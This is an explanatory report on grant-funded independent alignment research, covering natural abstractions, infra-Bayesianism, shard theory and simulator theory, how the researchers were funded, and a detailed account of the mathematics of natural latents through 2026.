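# Conceptual Alignment Frameworks Developed by Grant-Funded Independent Researchers

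## What are these frameworks, and who paid for them?

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Between about 2019 and 2023, a handful of researchers proposed general accounts of what minds, goals and AI systems are, hoping that later proofs and experiments on alignment could build on them. These researchers lived largely on philanthropic grants and published mainly on web forums. Five of their conceptual frameworks attracted a following: natural abstractions, selection theorems, infra-Bayesianism, shard theory and the simulator theory of language models. Simulator theory also led to cyborgism, a way of working in which a researcher thinks and writes together with a language model.

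### How AI systems learn

A neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Engineers feed the network an example, measure how far its output is from the right one with a formula called the loss, and let an algorithm shift every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough repetitions the network does its job well, but nobody can understand its weights just by reading them, or its activations, the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer while it runs.

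A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. To write, a program picks a word or fragment at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again. A set of non-negative probabilities that sum to one is a probability distribution. Its entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how uncertain the outcome is, where p runs over the probabilities of the possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has zero.

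In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number as its reward. The training algorithm then makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Developers of language models usually combine reinforcement learning with training the model to predict text. Quintin Pope, one of the founders of shard theory, said on AXRP, Daniel Filan's interview podcast about AI risk, that most of a model's thinking comes from learning to predict, and that a little reinforcement learning on top directs it to useful ends.

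The alignment problem arises because loss and reward are only stand-ins for what people want. A system can score well on them while having learned to pursue something else, and its developers cannot tell from the weights whether this has happened.

### Why begin with concepts?

Saying that a system "pursues something else" assumes we know what it means for a network to pursue anything. Around 2019, several researchers thought the field did not know this, and that its work would lack a solid foundation until it did. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind engineer, made a modest version of the point in a grant application that appears in the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* report (2020). Ngo wrote that many safety researchers considered inner alignment (whether the goals a system ends up with match the objective of its training) the hardest problem of all, yet had not had a term for it until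 very recently.

John Wentworth, who developed the first two frameworks, came to the same worry from biology. In AXRP's episode 15, from 2022, he described what happens when someone drops a sugar cube into a tray of *E. coli*. Each bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises. When the concentration falls, it stops, tumbles, and sets off in a random direction. Before long the whole population has gathered at the cube. Biologists describe the cell as modelling its surroundings and acting on a goal, but their working models are equations for chemical reactions, and nobody has a procedure for deriving the goal from the equations. Wentworth saw the same gap in neural networks. He believed that if people can intuitively understand such systems as agents, mathematics should be able to capture that understanding. He may be wrong, since an intuition can be useful without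 anything exact behind it.

Wentworth argues in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023) that rough definitions fail under optimisation. Suppose engineers worry that a secure device leaks secrets by radio, and design it so that the radio signal has zero correlation with the signals inside. An eavesdropper can still recover secrets from subtler statistical patterns. If the engineers instead reduce the mutual information (the number of bits by which knowing one signal reduces the entropy of the other) to zero, no eavesdropper can learn anything about the internal signals from the radio signal. Wentworth wanted equally robust definitions of "concept" and "agent", since a powerful AI optimising for a flawed definition would find the flaw.

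Vanessa Kosoy, who developed infra-Bayesianism, complained to Filan on AXRP that the standard theory of reinforcement learning treats an agent as an input channel and an output channel, with no physical world. A real AI runs on a machine inside the world it is trying to affect. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, named this problem embedded agency.

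Pope and janus, the pseudonymous author of simulator theory, also wanted better concepts, but they started from what training produces. Pope saw little value in theorising about ideal agents, because by 2023 deep learning was the only approach that had got machines to do much. For janus, the inherited language of agents and utility functions was a poor fit for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

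### The five frameworks

Wentworth developed the theory of natural abstractions in forum posts from 2019 onwards. Its central hypothesis is that the structure of the world makes some summaries more useful than others, so people and AI systems will tend to arrive at the same concepts. For example, the energy of a gas summarises nearly everything anyone can predict about its distant future.

Wentworth introduced his other framework, selection theorems, in 2021, though he soon regretted the name. A selection theorem is a result about what internal structure a system will have if evolution, training or some other process selected it for doing well in a class of environments. He proposed to collect such results and prove new ones.

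Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy published with Alex Appel in 2020, deals with an agent whose world is too complicated to be among the hypotheses it can consider. The agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of the usual one, and judges each plan by the worst case the set allows.

Pope and Alex Turner set out shard theory in September 2022. They hold that human values are "shards", learned influences on decisions that become active in certain contexts. For example, being with a friend can activate habits that smiles have rewarded in the past. Pope and Turner expect reward to shape AI systems in a similar way.

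In the same month, janus published the founding essay of simulator theory. In this theory, a language model is more like a set of physical laws than a person, because it can produce a character (a "simulacrum") with almost any goal without having that goal itself. In February 2023, Nicholas Kees Dupuis and janus proposed cyborgism, which would use such models to speed up alignment research while a human controls the direction of the text.

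### Grants in place of salaries

Much of the money came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a small grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out where donations do the most good. The fund received $675,000 from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn through another philanthropic body, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, *July 2021*, 2021). In 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 per cent of the fund's money (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). The grants were small and went to individuals, but a good part of the money behind them came from a few very large donors.

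The table lists the main grants to the researchers who developed these frameworks. Its entries come from the Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* and *May 2021* reports, Habryka (2019), and Bergal, Zhang and colleagues.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | November 2019 | $30,000 | A theory of abstraction for embedded agency |
| Vanessa Kosoy | November 2020 | $100,000 | A mathematical theory of general AI and its alignment |
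| John Wentworth | April 2021 | $35,000 | Tools to test the natural abstraction hypothesis |
| Alex Turner | 2022 | $31,500 | Supplement to a research fellowship at Berkeley |
| John Wentworth | September 2022 | $180,000 | A year's research on applications of natural abstraction |
| Alex Turner and team | March 2023 | $115,411 | Understanding and controlling what drives a network's decisions |
| Nicholas Kees Dupuis | March 2023 | $120,000 | Making language models useful for alignment research without advancing their capabilities |
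| Alex Turner | April 2023 | $220,000 | A year's research on shard theory and on the inner workings of systems trained by reward |
| Vanessa Kosoy | April 2023 | $100,000 | Half of a two-year stipend for her research agenda |

These awards total about $932,000 over three and a half years. The list is incomplete. Turner had three earlier grants of $30,000 each for doctoral work on other subjects, and 52 of the fund's grantees in 2022 and early 2023 asked it not to publish a report on them. Wentworth expected to earn about $90,000 in 2021, so he must have had income besides the $35,000 in the table.

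The jump in award size reflects a policy on pay. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who evaluated Turner and Kosoy, aimed to pay 30 per cent less than industry would, and thought the self-employed needed 20 to 40 per cent more than employees to cover insurance, taxes and administration. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in late 2022 and effective altruism lost a large source of money, Habryka was no longer sure that such stipends were affordable. By then the fund had raised its standard for grants to a level that would have excluded 28 per cent of those it made earlier that year.

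The managers thought they were paying mostly for a person's judgement. Evan Hubinger, who evaluated Wentworth in 2021, found the project exciting but would have backed him anyway, because he thought researchers with a record of good work deserved "a sort of tenure". Four of the six managers gave that application the highest possible score. Habryka disagreed quite strongly with the direction of Turner's research but still ranked the grants to Turner among the fund's best of recent years. He did not fully understand Kosoy's agenda, so he relied on references, including strongly positive ones from MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Three years later he still had not found anyone who could explain the agenda to him in a fairly straightforward way. This is a reasonable way to fund people in a field without settled standards, but it makes a grant weak evidence for the theory it paid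 for.

Some managers had doubts about funding independent research. Adam Gleave set a fairly high bar for long-term independent work because he thought it was hard to be productive in isolation. Daniel Eth, a guest manager, feared that a researcher working alone would drift away from the field's real concerns and get too little feedback to notice.

### Forums and mentors in place of journals

When these researchers got feedback, it came mostly from two linked websites. LessWrong is a public forum on reasoning and AI, and the Alignment Forum is its specialist offshoot, where only approved members can post directly. No editor or referee reviews posts before they appear, and readers comment and vote within hours. Kosoy had written three papers by the time Filan interviewed her, yet she and Appel published infra-Bayesianism as a sequence of posts.

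Writing on the forums also served as a credential. Wentworth, who never went to graduate school, left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and got his first grant a year later. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), he wrote that applicants needed an unusually clear application, a reference from someone the managers trusted, or visible online writing that showed they understood the problem. For newcomers, the writing was the most likely route. The application itself took about a day. Habryka, who also led the team that ran LessWrong, gave Wentworth's posts and leading researchers' comments on them as one of the main reasons for the 2019 grant.

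Newcomers could also find a mentor. SERI MATS, a programme with roots at Stanford, brought junior researchers to a shared office in Berkeley for eight weeks to work under established ones. The fund gave it $316,000 in June 2022, when Wentworth was one of its seven mentors. Programmes like this one helped the frameworks acquire a second generation, and the fund often paid for what came next:

- David Udell received $100,000 to spend a year with "Team Shard", the group around shard theory, after finishing the programme.
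- Quentin Feuillade-Montixi received $32,000 to work on cyborgism in London, with janus and Dupuis as mentors.
- Viktoria Malyasova received $4,400 to study infra-Bayesianism before the programme began.
- Lucius Bushnaq, Callum McDougall and Avery Griffin received $125,000 to investigate why neural networks divide into modules, a question close to selection theorems.

### How independent were the authors?

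In this report, an independent researcher is someone whose research is funded by grants rather than by a salaried post at a laboratory, institute or university. The authors fit that description to very different degrees when their main texts appeared.

| Author | Framework and date | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | Natural abstractions, from 2019; selection theorems, 2021 | Self-employed, with grants from the Long-Term Future Fund |
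| Vanessa Kosoy | Infra-Bayesianism, 2020 | Research associate at MIRI; first grant in the table three months later |
| Quintin Pope | Shard theory, 2022 | Doctoral student at Oregon State University |
| Alex Turner | Shard theory, 2022 | Postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley, with a grant on top |
| janus | Simulator theory, 2022 | Working at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London |
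| Nicholas Kees Dupuis | Cyborgism, 2023 | Received a year's stipend the month after publication |

Only Wentworth fits the label "independent researcher" without qualification. He distinguished two meanings of "independent", being self-employed and setting one's own research agenda. Kosoy was independent in the second sense throughout, and Habryka described her work as independent research even though she had a post at MIRI, which later paid the other half of her stipend. For Pope, shard theory had little to do with his university research, which applied language-processing methods to biological data. Turner's centre, CHAI, was happy to be associated with the theory and summarised it on its website in *The Shard Theory of Human Values*. He moved to full-time grant funding only with the award of April 2023. The label fits janus worst because simulator theory, although it circulated on the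 forums, came out of a company.

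## When does the theory of natural abstractions guarantee that two minds share a concept?

Two agents can make the same predictions while reasoning with different internal variables. Suppose Alice and Bob watch repeated tosses of a bent coin. Alice believes the coin has a bias, a fixed chance of landing heads, and starts out thinking every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Bob has no concept of bias. After seeing h heads in n tosses, he sets the chance of heads on the next toss at (h + 1)/(n + 2). Alice's beliefs imply the same formula, so their odds agree on every toss, and nobody could tell from their bets which of them has the concept.

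Philosophers associate this indeterminacy with W. V. O. Quine. It is a problem for AI alignment because an AI might predict the world as well as we do with nothing inside it that corresponds to a tree or a person. The bias in Alice's head is a latent variable, or latent, which is a quantity in a model that explains observations but is not directly observed. Wentworth pointed out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) that human values are also about latents. People care about trees, cars and each other, and rarely about the quantum state of the universe. To tell an AI what we want, we need to translate our latents into its own. Wentworth and Lorell worked out in *Natural Latents* (2025) when such a translation must exist. The Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the work.

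### What the hypothesis claims

The natural abstraction hypothesis bundles together three claims, which Wentworth named abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence.

Abstractability means that, for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system contains all the information about the system that matters far away from it. A gear contains a huge number of vibrating atoms, but predicting the rest of the gearbox requires only the gear's angle of rotation. In Wentworth's other example, billions of things could in principle affect the speed of a sled on a slope, including the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls about a dozen of them gets the same speed every time.

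Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. Convergence is the claim that minds built in a wide variety of ways learn approximately the same summaries. Wentworth hoped to prove theorems about convergence, but he regarded the whole hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim.

A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* accepted that the world offers useful abstractions but doubted that they are unique, since competing schools within a science seem to get by with different ones. Alignment becomes much easier only if the abstractions are unique, or nearly so.

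In *Natural Abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's theory, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) made the uniqueness claim more exact. One mind might track a gear's rotation speed and temperature, while another tracks a weighted sum of the two. There are infinitely many such sums, and they form a continuum. On their reading, the hypothesis requires a roughly discrete set of natural abstractions that includes speed and temperature but not the sums. It also requires that any sufficiently general mind can learn the whole set. Someone who has never seen snow, for example, lacks the concept but can learn it from a few examples. If each mind could learn only part of the set, an AI might think entirely in natural abstractions that no human could grasp.

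Chan, Lang and Jenner use the example of a mouse fleeing from a cat to explain why different minds would agree on concepts. The mouse needs to know the cat's position and direction but not the movement of each hair, because noise drowns out such small effects long before they could reach the mouse. The same is true for nearly any other creature interested in the cat, whatever its reason.

### Information at a distance

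Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) models the world mathematically as a game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. M₀ is the original message, and Mₙ is what the nth player hears. Each message depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, so the sequence is a Markov chain. The mutual information between them, I(M₀; Mₙ), can never rise along the line, because no player can restore what an earlier one lost. It also can't fall below zero, so it must approach a limit. Near that limit, almost no more information is lost at each step, so the players must be passing on whatever remains almost perfectly.

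Suppose the message is the results of two fair coin flips, one with a gold coin and one with a silver coin. Every player repeats the gold result correctly but misreports the silver result one time in ten. After one whisper, the listener has about 0.53 bits of information about the silver flip, and after ten whispers, less than 0.01. The listener still gets the full bit about the gold flip, however long the line is.

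Perfect transmission requires what Wentworth calls a deterministic constraint: some feature of one message always equals some feature of the next. Leon Lang, in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* (2023), gave an exact version for variables with finitely many values. The equality I(M₀; Mₙ) = I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) holds exactly when there are functions f and g such that

f(Mₙ) = g(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1,

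and f(Mₙ) and g(Mₙ₊₁) each carry everything that their message reveals about M₀. In the proof, f(m) is the entire set of probabilities that a listener should assign to possible originals after hearing m. If no information disappears between two neighbours, both must end up with the same probabilities, and that is the constraint.

Wentworth's standard physical example is a sealed box of gas. Every real observer starts with some uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, and each collision multiplies it. Chaos soon erases everything the observer knew about the gas except its conserved quantities: total energy, number of molecules and volume. The best remaining forecast is the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard formula for the spread of molecular speeds, calculated from those quantities. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth stresses that this is a property of the gas, so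 it limits humans, aliens and superintelligences alike. An observer could do better only by knowing the starting conditions precisely enough and computing every collision.

A constraint can carry information over long distances even if it becomes exact only in the limit. Wentworth illustrates this loophole with string. Someone cuts two pieces to match the length of an original, throws the original away, and repeats the process with each new piece. Each cut adds an independent error with standard deviation σ, so no piece reliably matches its parent. But the average length changes less with each generation, because the errors cancel out over more pieces. After many generations, all the pieces together give as much information about the original length as one measurement with an error of σ.

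One commenter on the post called the mathematics "pretty tautological", which seems fair. The theorem allows f to be a listener's complete set of probabilities for the original message. That set necessarily carries everything relevant, and it is not very surprising that the probabilities eventually settle down. The theorem offers no general way to discover which quantities persist in a system. We know from physics that in a gas they are energy, number of particles and volume. The theorem did lead Wentworth to look for quantities that hardly change from one layer of a system to the next. He also believes that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, but that is a conjecture about people and needs separate evidence.

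### From distance to redundancy

Information that reaches a distant part of a system has passed through every layer on the way, so an observer could measure it at any of them. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022), Wentworth used this repetition to identify good abstractions. For example, an observer can calculate how fast a whole gear is turning from any small patch of it, using the average velocity of the patch's atoms and their distance from the axle. The random thermal motion of one atom gives no information about the far side of the gear.

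Wentworth tried to define redundancy by resampling. The procedure picks a random variable in a system, redraws it from its distribution given all the others, and repeats this many times. Any information about the original state that survives must have been stored in more than one place. Later in 2022 he proposed another definition, the smallest latent that makes all the variables independent of one another. He told Chan, Lang and Jenner that he was less confident in these definitions than in most of his other claims. The three could only sketch the argument connecting resampling to the Telephone Theorem, and were not sure that anyone could prove it.

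The early mathematics also worked poorly with approximations, a serious defect in a theory about ordinary objects. Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell spent much of 2023 and 2024 developing a replacement, the natural latent.

### Mediation and redundancy

X₁ and X₂ are two parts of the world, such as two well-separated chunks of the gas. A latent Λ is natural over them if it satisfies mediation and redundancy.

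Mediation means that the parts are independent once we know the latent:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

Anything the parts have in common must go through Λ. Redundancy means that each part alone determines the latent, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions. A thermometer gives the same reading in either chunk, and once the temperature is known, the molecules in one chunk give no further information about those in the other. The colour of a bicycle is redundant over small patches of a photograph of it, but it would fail to mediate between the patches if they also shared something else, such as the same lighting.

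Real systems satisfy these conditions only roughly, so Wentworth and Lorell attach an error to each, measured in bits. The mediation error δ is an upper bound on I(X₁; X₂ | Λ), the information one part gives about the other when we know the latent. The redundancy error ε is an upper bound on both H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂), the entropy left in the latent after we inspect a single part. When both errors are zero, these conditions reduce to the exact definitions.

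Many systems have no exact natural latent. One exists only if some feature of X₁ always equals a feature of X₂, and knowing that feature makes X₁ and X₂ independent. Two fair coins rigged to match nine times in ten don't meet these conditions. The only features they always share are trivial ones, and knowing those leaves the coins dependent. They have at best an approximate natural latent with large errors.

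### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The paper's central theorem is that if a latent Λ satisfies mediation over a set of parts, and another latent R satisfies redundancy over the same parts, then Λ determines R.

The exact version has a short proof. Because R is redundant, we can compute it from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ, so anything computed from X₁ is then independent of anything computed from X₂. Since R can be computed from either one, R is independent of itself given Λ. For any value r, the probability that R = r given Λ must therefore equal its own square, so it must be 0 or 1. This means that once we know Λ, the value of R is certain.

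With errors, a little uncertainty remains:

H(R | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(R | X₁) + H(R | X₂) ≤ δ + 2ε.

The terms come from splitting the uncertainty about R given Λ into the part that would remain after learning X₁ and the part that X₁ would remove. The first part is at most H(R | X₁). The second part is I(R; X₁ | Λ), which cannot exceed the information that R and X₂ together give about X₁, given Λ. X₂ provides I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) of that information, and R adds at most H(R | X₂), because that is the most uncertainty about R that can remain after seeing X₂.

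Wentworth and Lorell give a numerical example. Carol has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median of the flips, which is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The batches are X₁ and X₂, the bias is Λ, and the median of the first batch is R.

Given the bias, the flips are all independent, so δ = 0. The first batch determines its own median exactly, and the second batch nearly determines it too. If the second batch contains 700 heads, heads were almost certainly the majority in the first batch as well. Carol is in real doubt only if the split was close to even. Her average remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits, computed by summing over all 1,001 × 1,001 possible pairs of head counts.

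The paper checks this figure with a rough estimate. A thousand flips determine a bias to within about 1/√1,000, or 0.03, in either direction. The median is a toss-up, worth about 1 bit, only if the bias lies within 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6 per cent of the time. This gives 0.06 bits.

The theorem guarantees that the bias determines Carol's median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. One of the two redundancy errors is zero, so keeping them separate halves the bound to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but reasonable.

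The median is redundant but not natural. If Carol knows only that most flips in the first batch were heads, learning whether the split was 510 to 490 or 900 to 100 would still change her forecast of the second batch. The bias mediates exactly, and both batches give nearly the same estimate of it, although no finite number of flips determines it precisely (a separate conjecture concerns whether latents known only statistically can be exchanged for deterministic ones). The guaranteed error grows with the number of parts the system is divided into, so treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500 gives much better results than treating them as 1,000 separate rolls.

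### The translation theorem

Alice and Bob now have a general pair of observables. They agree on how to divide what they see into X₁ and X₂, and they assign the same probabilities to every combination of the two, but they may disagree about everything else. Each uses a latent that explains all the interaction between X₁ and X₂, so each latent satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, without knowing which latent he has chosen, exactly when her latent is natural.

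One direction follows directly from the previous theorem. Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's is a mediator, so Bob's latent determines hers. Her concept has a definite meaning in Bob's model even if he has never heard of it, because it is a function of things he also observes.

For the converse, suppose Bob chooses X₁, the complete state of the first chunk, as his latent. This choice trivially satisfies mediation, because once X₁ is known, X₂ can add no information about it. If Alice's guarantee covers this choice, X₁ must determine her latent. Bob could equally have chosen X₂, so X₂ must determine it as well. Those two requirements together are redundancy, and her latent already satisfies mediation, so it must be natural. If the conditions hold only approximately, the same argument holds up to some error.

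If both agents use natural latents, each agent's latent determines the other's. The agents then share the same concept up to relabelling, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

In the earlier post *A Correspondence Theorem*, Wentworth asked for theorems identifying which parts of a model must reappear in any better theory, and proved one for models that predict a deterministic relationship between observables. The new theorem also covers approximate relationships. A physicist who works with natural latents can expect them to carry over to a new theory if the old theory was right about the two parts in question and the new one explains how those parts interact.

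The temperature Alice uses is a function of the unhelpful Bob's latent, because the state of every molecule in a chunk determines the chunk's temperature. Yet Bob has no concept of temperature in any ordinary sense. His memory holds a vast list of positions and velocities, and someone reading it would have to know already what to compute from it. The theorem guarantees that the information is there, but not that it sits in one place or is practical to extract.

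Wentworth and Lorell argue that real minds would be less perverse than Bob. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, in the sense that every other mediator contains it, so a mind that must predict one thing from another with limited memory should tend to settle on it. It is also the largest redundant variable, so a mind that cannot rely on any single input should favor it too. The argument is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition about how minds develop. They have not yet proved convergence, the claim that matters most for alignment, and it would take experiments to find out whether trained networks converge in practice.

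### Finding the AI's concept and redirecting its search

Wentworth restates his alignment plan around the end of most years, and it has changed little. Researchers would learn enough about abstraction to make interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, work reliably. They would then search an AI's internal concepts for one that captures what people want and make it the target of the AI's planning.

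Wentworth described the last step in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". He assumed that the AI has learned concepts that match ours, and that it chooses its actions with a general search process that takes a goal as input, as a route planner takes a destination. Engineers could then find that input and write in a new goal, expressed in the AI's internal language. This would eliminate the inner alignment problem, because engineers would set the system's goal directly instead of hoping that training had instilled it. Somebody would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth guessed that "user intention" would be easier to express than "human values". He did not think the method was robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be fatal.

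Wentworth works on the theory of abstraction, instead of on retargeting itself, because researchers do not know what a concept looks like inside a network, and he expects this gap to hinder many other approaches to alignment too. Researchers have tried treating single neurons, or directions in the space of activations, as the units, but have kept finding units that respond to several unrelated things. Wentworth argues in *The Plan − 2023 Version* that they have guessed the wrong units, while some others conclude that networks are irreducibly messy. With a mathematical account of concepts, he argues, they would know what to look for.

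The assumption about search drew the sharpest objections. One commenter on the 2022 post expected trained systems to rely mainly on specialised rules of thumb and only a little on search. Another gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with a great deal of knowledge about how to win. If its goal were changed to collecting as many pawns as possible, its tables of winning endgames would become useless. Wentworth replied that many rules of thumb depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a helpful guide between any two points. He argued that people are retargetable too, citing a colleague who had done many unrelated jobs, including finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. The first commenter came to accept that an AI could be built this way but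 still doubted that most would be. Natural latents do not help to settle this, since they describe what a mind might represent, not how it plans.

The mathematics is also incomplete. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth calls natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem so far, but he grants that they help much more with identifying which information a good summary contains than with deciding how to represent it. They also give no general method for finding the laws that connect high-level quantities, such as the one relating a gas's pressure to its temperature. In 2025 he and Lorell shifted their main effort to finding the next foothold. One route is to work out how networks come to encode patterns in their training data, and then to identify natural abstractions in trained networks.

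Even a complete theory might not cover the concepts needed for alignment. A commenter on the 2025 update argued that love and humour depend on how human minds happen to work, so an AI built differently may have no natural use for them. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* raises a related worry, that an AI's concept of what we care about could be very fuzzy. The translation theorem makes both worries more precise, because its guarantee covers a concept only if two parts of the world each determine it and have nothing else in common once we know it. Two chunks of gas meet this condition for temperature. For "what this user wants", an obvious pair is the user's words and actions, but these often conflict, and then the redundancy error could be large.

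## Did the mathematics of natural latents hold up?

The translation theorem covers latents that each part of a system determines almost exactly. The bias of a coin, a common example in work on the theory, does not meet this condition. Suppose Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 and writes its bias as a number with 20 binary digits. From the first batch she learns roughly the first four digits, which leaves about 16 bits of entropy in the rest. If she used 40 digits, about 36 bits would remain.

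Even so, the two batches contain nearly the same information about the bias. Once Carol has seen the first, the second adds only about half a bit, because doubling the number of flips narrows her estimate by a factor of √2. The theory therefore has two versions of the redundancy condition:

- For a deterministic natural latent, H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) must be small, as in the translation theorem.
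- For a stochastic natural latent, I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) must be small. Someone who has seen one part learns little more about the latent from the other.

Both kinds of natural latent must also satisfy mediation. The exact bias is a stochastic natural latent, at least roughly. A latent that records only whether the bias is above or below one half is like Carol's median, in that it has deterministic redundancy but mediates badly. Carol could compromise by keeping the first few digits. Each digit she drops makes the latent easier to read off a single batch but worse at explaining what the batches have in common.

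### Why the theory needed a conjecture

Stochastic latents are more general than deterministic ones, and researchers can test for them in data by looking for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. Their weakness is that they can include irrelevant information. If Alice appends a private coin flip to a stochastic natural latent, the result still meets every condition, because neither part of the world contains any information about her coin. But Bob cannot compute the coin flip, so he cannot translate her latent into his. Wentworth and Lorell based an earlier version of their paper on stochastic latents, and complained that this put an "ugly and confusing caveat" on everything in it. The deterministic version has no such caveat, and they had shown in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024) that it also gives shorter proofs and tighter bounds.

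John Wentworth and David Lorell conjectured that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists with small errors, a deterministic one also exists with errors of comparable size. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof, and said that a factor of 2 or 3 between the errors would be acceptable.

The conjecture is easy to prove when the error is zero, because the possible pairs of X₁ and X₂ then fall into separate blocks, one for each value of the feature they share. The block's label is a deterministic natural latent, and every stochastic natural latent is that label plus noise. With a coin, the pairs form a continuous band instead, and there is no obvious place to divide it.

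### The proof that failed

Nobody collected the money, and in August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell announced their own proof, with a factor of 9, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (the symbol ∃ means "there exists"). They had spent most of four months on the problem and expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result.

The first step was resampling. Carol looks only at the first batch and draws a new bias at random from the values it makes plausible. Because the draw depends only on the first batch, the second batch adds no information about it, and one of the redundancy conditions now holds exactly. A companion post, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, argued that the other redundancy error would stay small. The second step improved the resampled latent until no error could be reduced without increasing another.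 The latent's values then fell into groups, with every value in a group giving identical predictions about one of the observables, and merging each group produced a deterministic latent.

A reader of the proof suggested the example of a bathroom, whose temperature predicts whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Neither fact reveals the exact temperature. Merging temperatures would leave a latent with two values, "temperatures at which the mirror fogs" and "temperatures at which it doesn't". Another reader pointed out that this works only if skin and mirror react at about the same temperature.

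Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen tried to tighten the factor in the proof, but after about 20 hours they found a fatal flaw in the resampling step (*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, 2026). The argument scaled two sets of probabilities down together, then used an approximation that is accurate only when the two are nearly equal. Scaling doesn't change the ratio between them, so if one probability starts out twice as large as another, the approximation never becomes accurate. In their first counterexamples, resampling multiplied the error by more than 10, and with Lorell's help they found cases where the factor has no upper bound. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own tests and attributed them to rounding error. One of the two critics had also assumed this and spent a day looking for the bug.

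That was in October 2025. The translation theorem still held, because its proof assumes deterministic latents. But the theory no longer gave any assurance that such latents are common enough to matter, and Wentworth and Lorell soon estimated a more than 80 per cent chance that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their work.

Lorell repaired the resampling step within about two weeks, but only by changing how error is measured. The original theorem used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra bits needed to encode data from one distribution with a code designed for another. Lorell (2025), in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, used the gentler Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two. With this measure, each error after resampling is at most five times the sum of the original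 errors. Lorell was unsure whether the rest of the theory could use the new measure. One commenter thought KL divergence was the principled choice because it measures how much a mind loses by predicting with the wrong model. I think that is right, because a theory of why minds converge on concepts needs a measure of error that minds have a reason to reduce.

### Searching by computer

Harwood and Gillen then looked for a counterexample to the conjecture itself and did not find one. They started from two latents that exist for any pair of variables. A constant latent has no redundancy error and a mediation error of I(X₁; X₂), so it works well when the variables are nearly independent. A latent that copies X₁ has no mediation error and a redundancy error of H(X₁ | X₂), so it works well when the variables nearly match. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, an interim report, Harwood reports that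 the best deterministic latent in their tests switched from a copy to a constant as the correlation weakened.

The hard cases lie in between. For two fair coins with an adjustable correlation, the total error of the best deterministic latent peaked at about 1.82 times that of the best stochastic one. Searches over variables with three possible values each found a ratio of about 1.79. The pair came close to a proof for the fair coins but had no promising approach to the general case. They hoped to show that no stochastic latent could do much better than the constant and the copies, but a commenter ruled that out with two strings whose first halves are identical and whose second halves are independent. The shared half is a perfect natural latent, while the constant and the copies all have large errors.

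The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, funded Harwood's part of this work, so by then the theory had received some government money as well as philanthropic grants. The two researchers guessed that an automated theorem prover might solve the problem in a year or two.

### A proof that nobody reads

Finding a proof took seven months. In August 2026, after about a month of experiments with language models, Lorell posted a proof that for any two variables with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose three errors add up to at most 1771 times the sum of the errors of any stochastic latent. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

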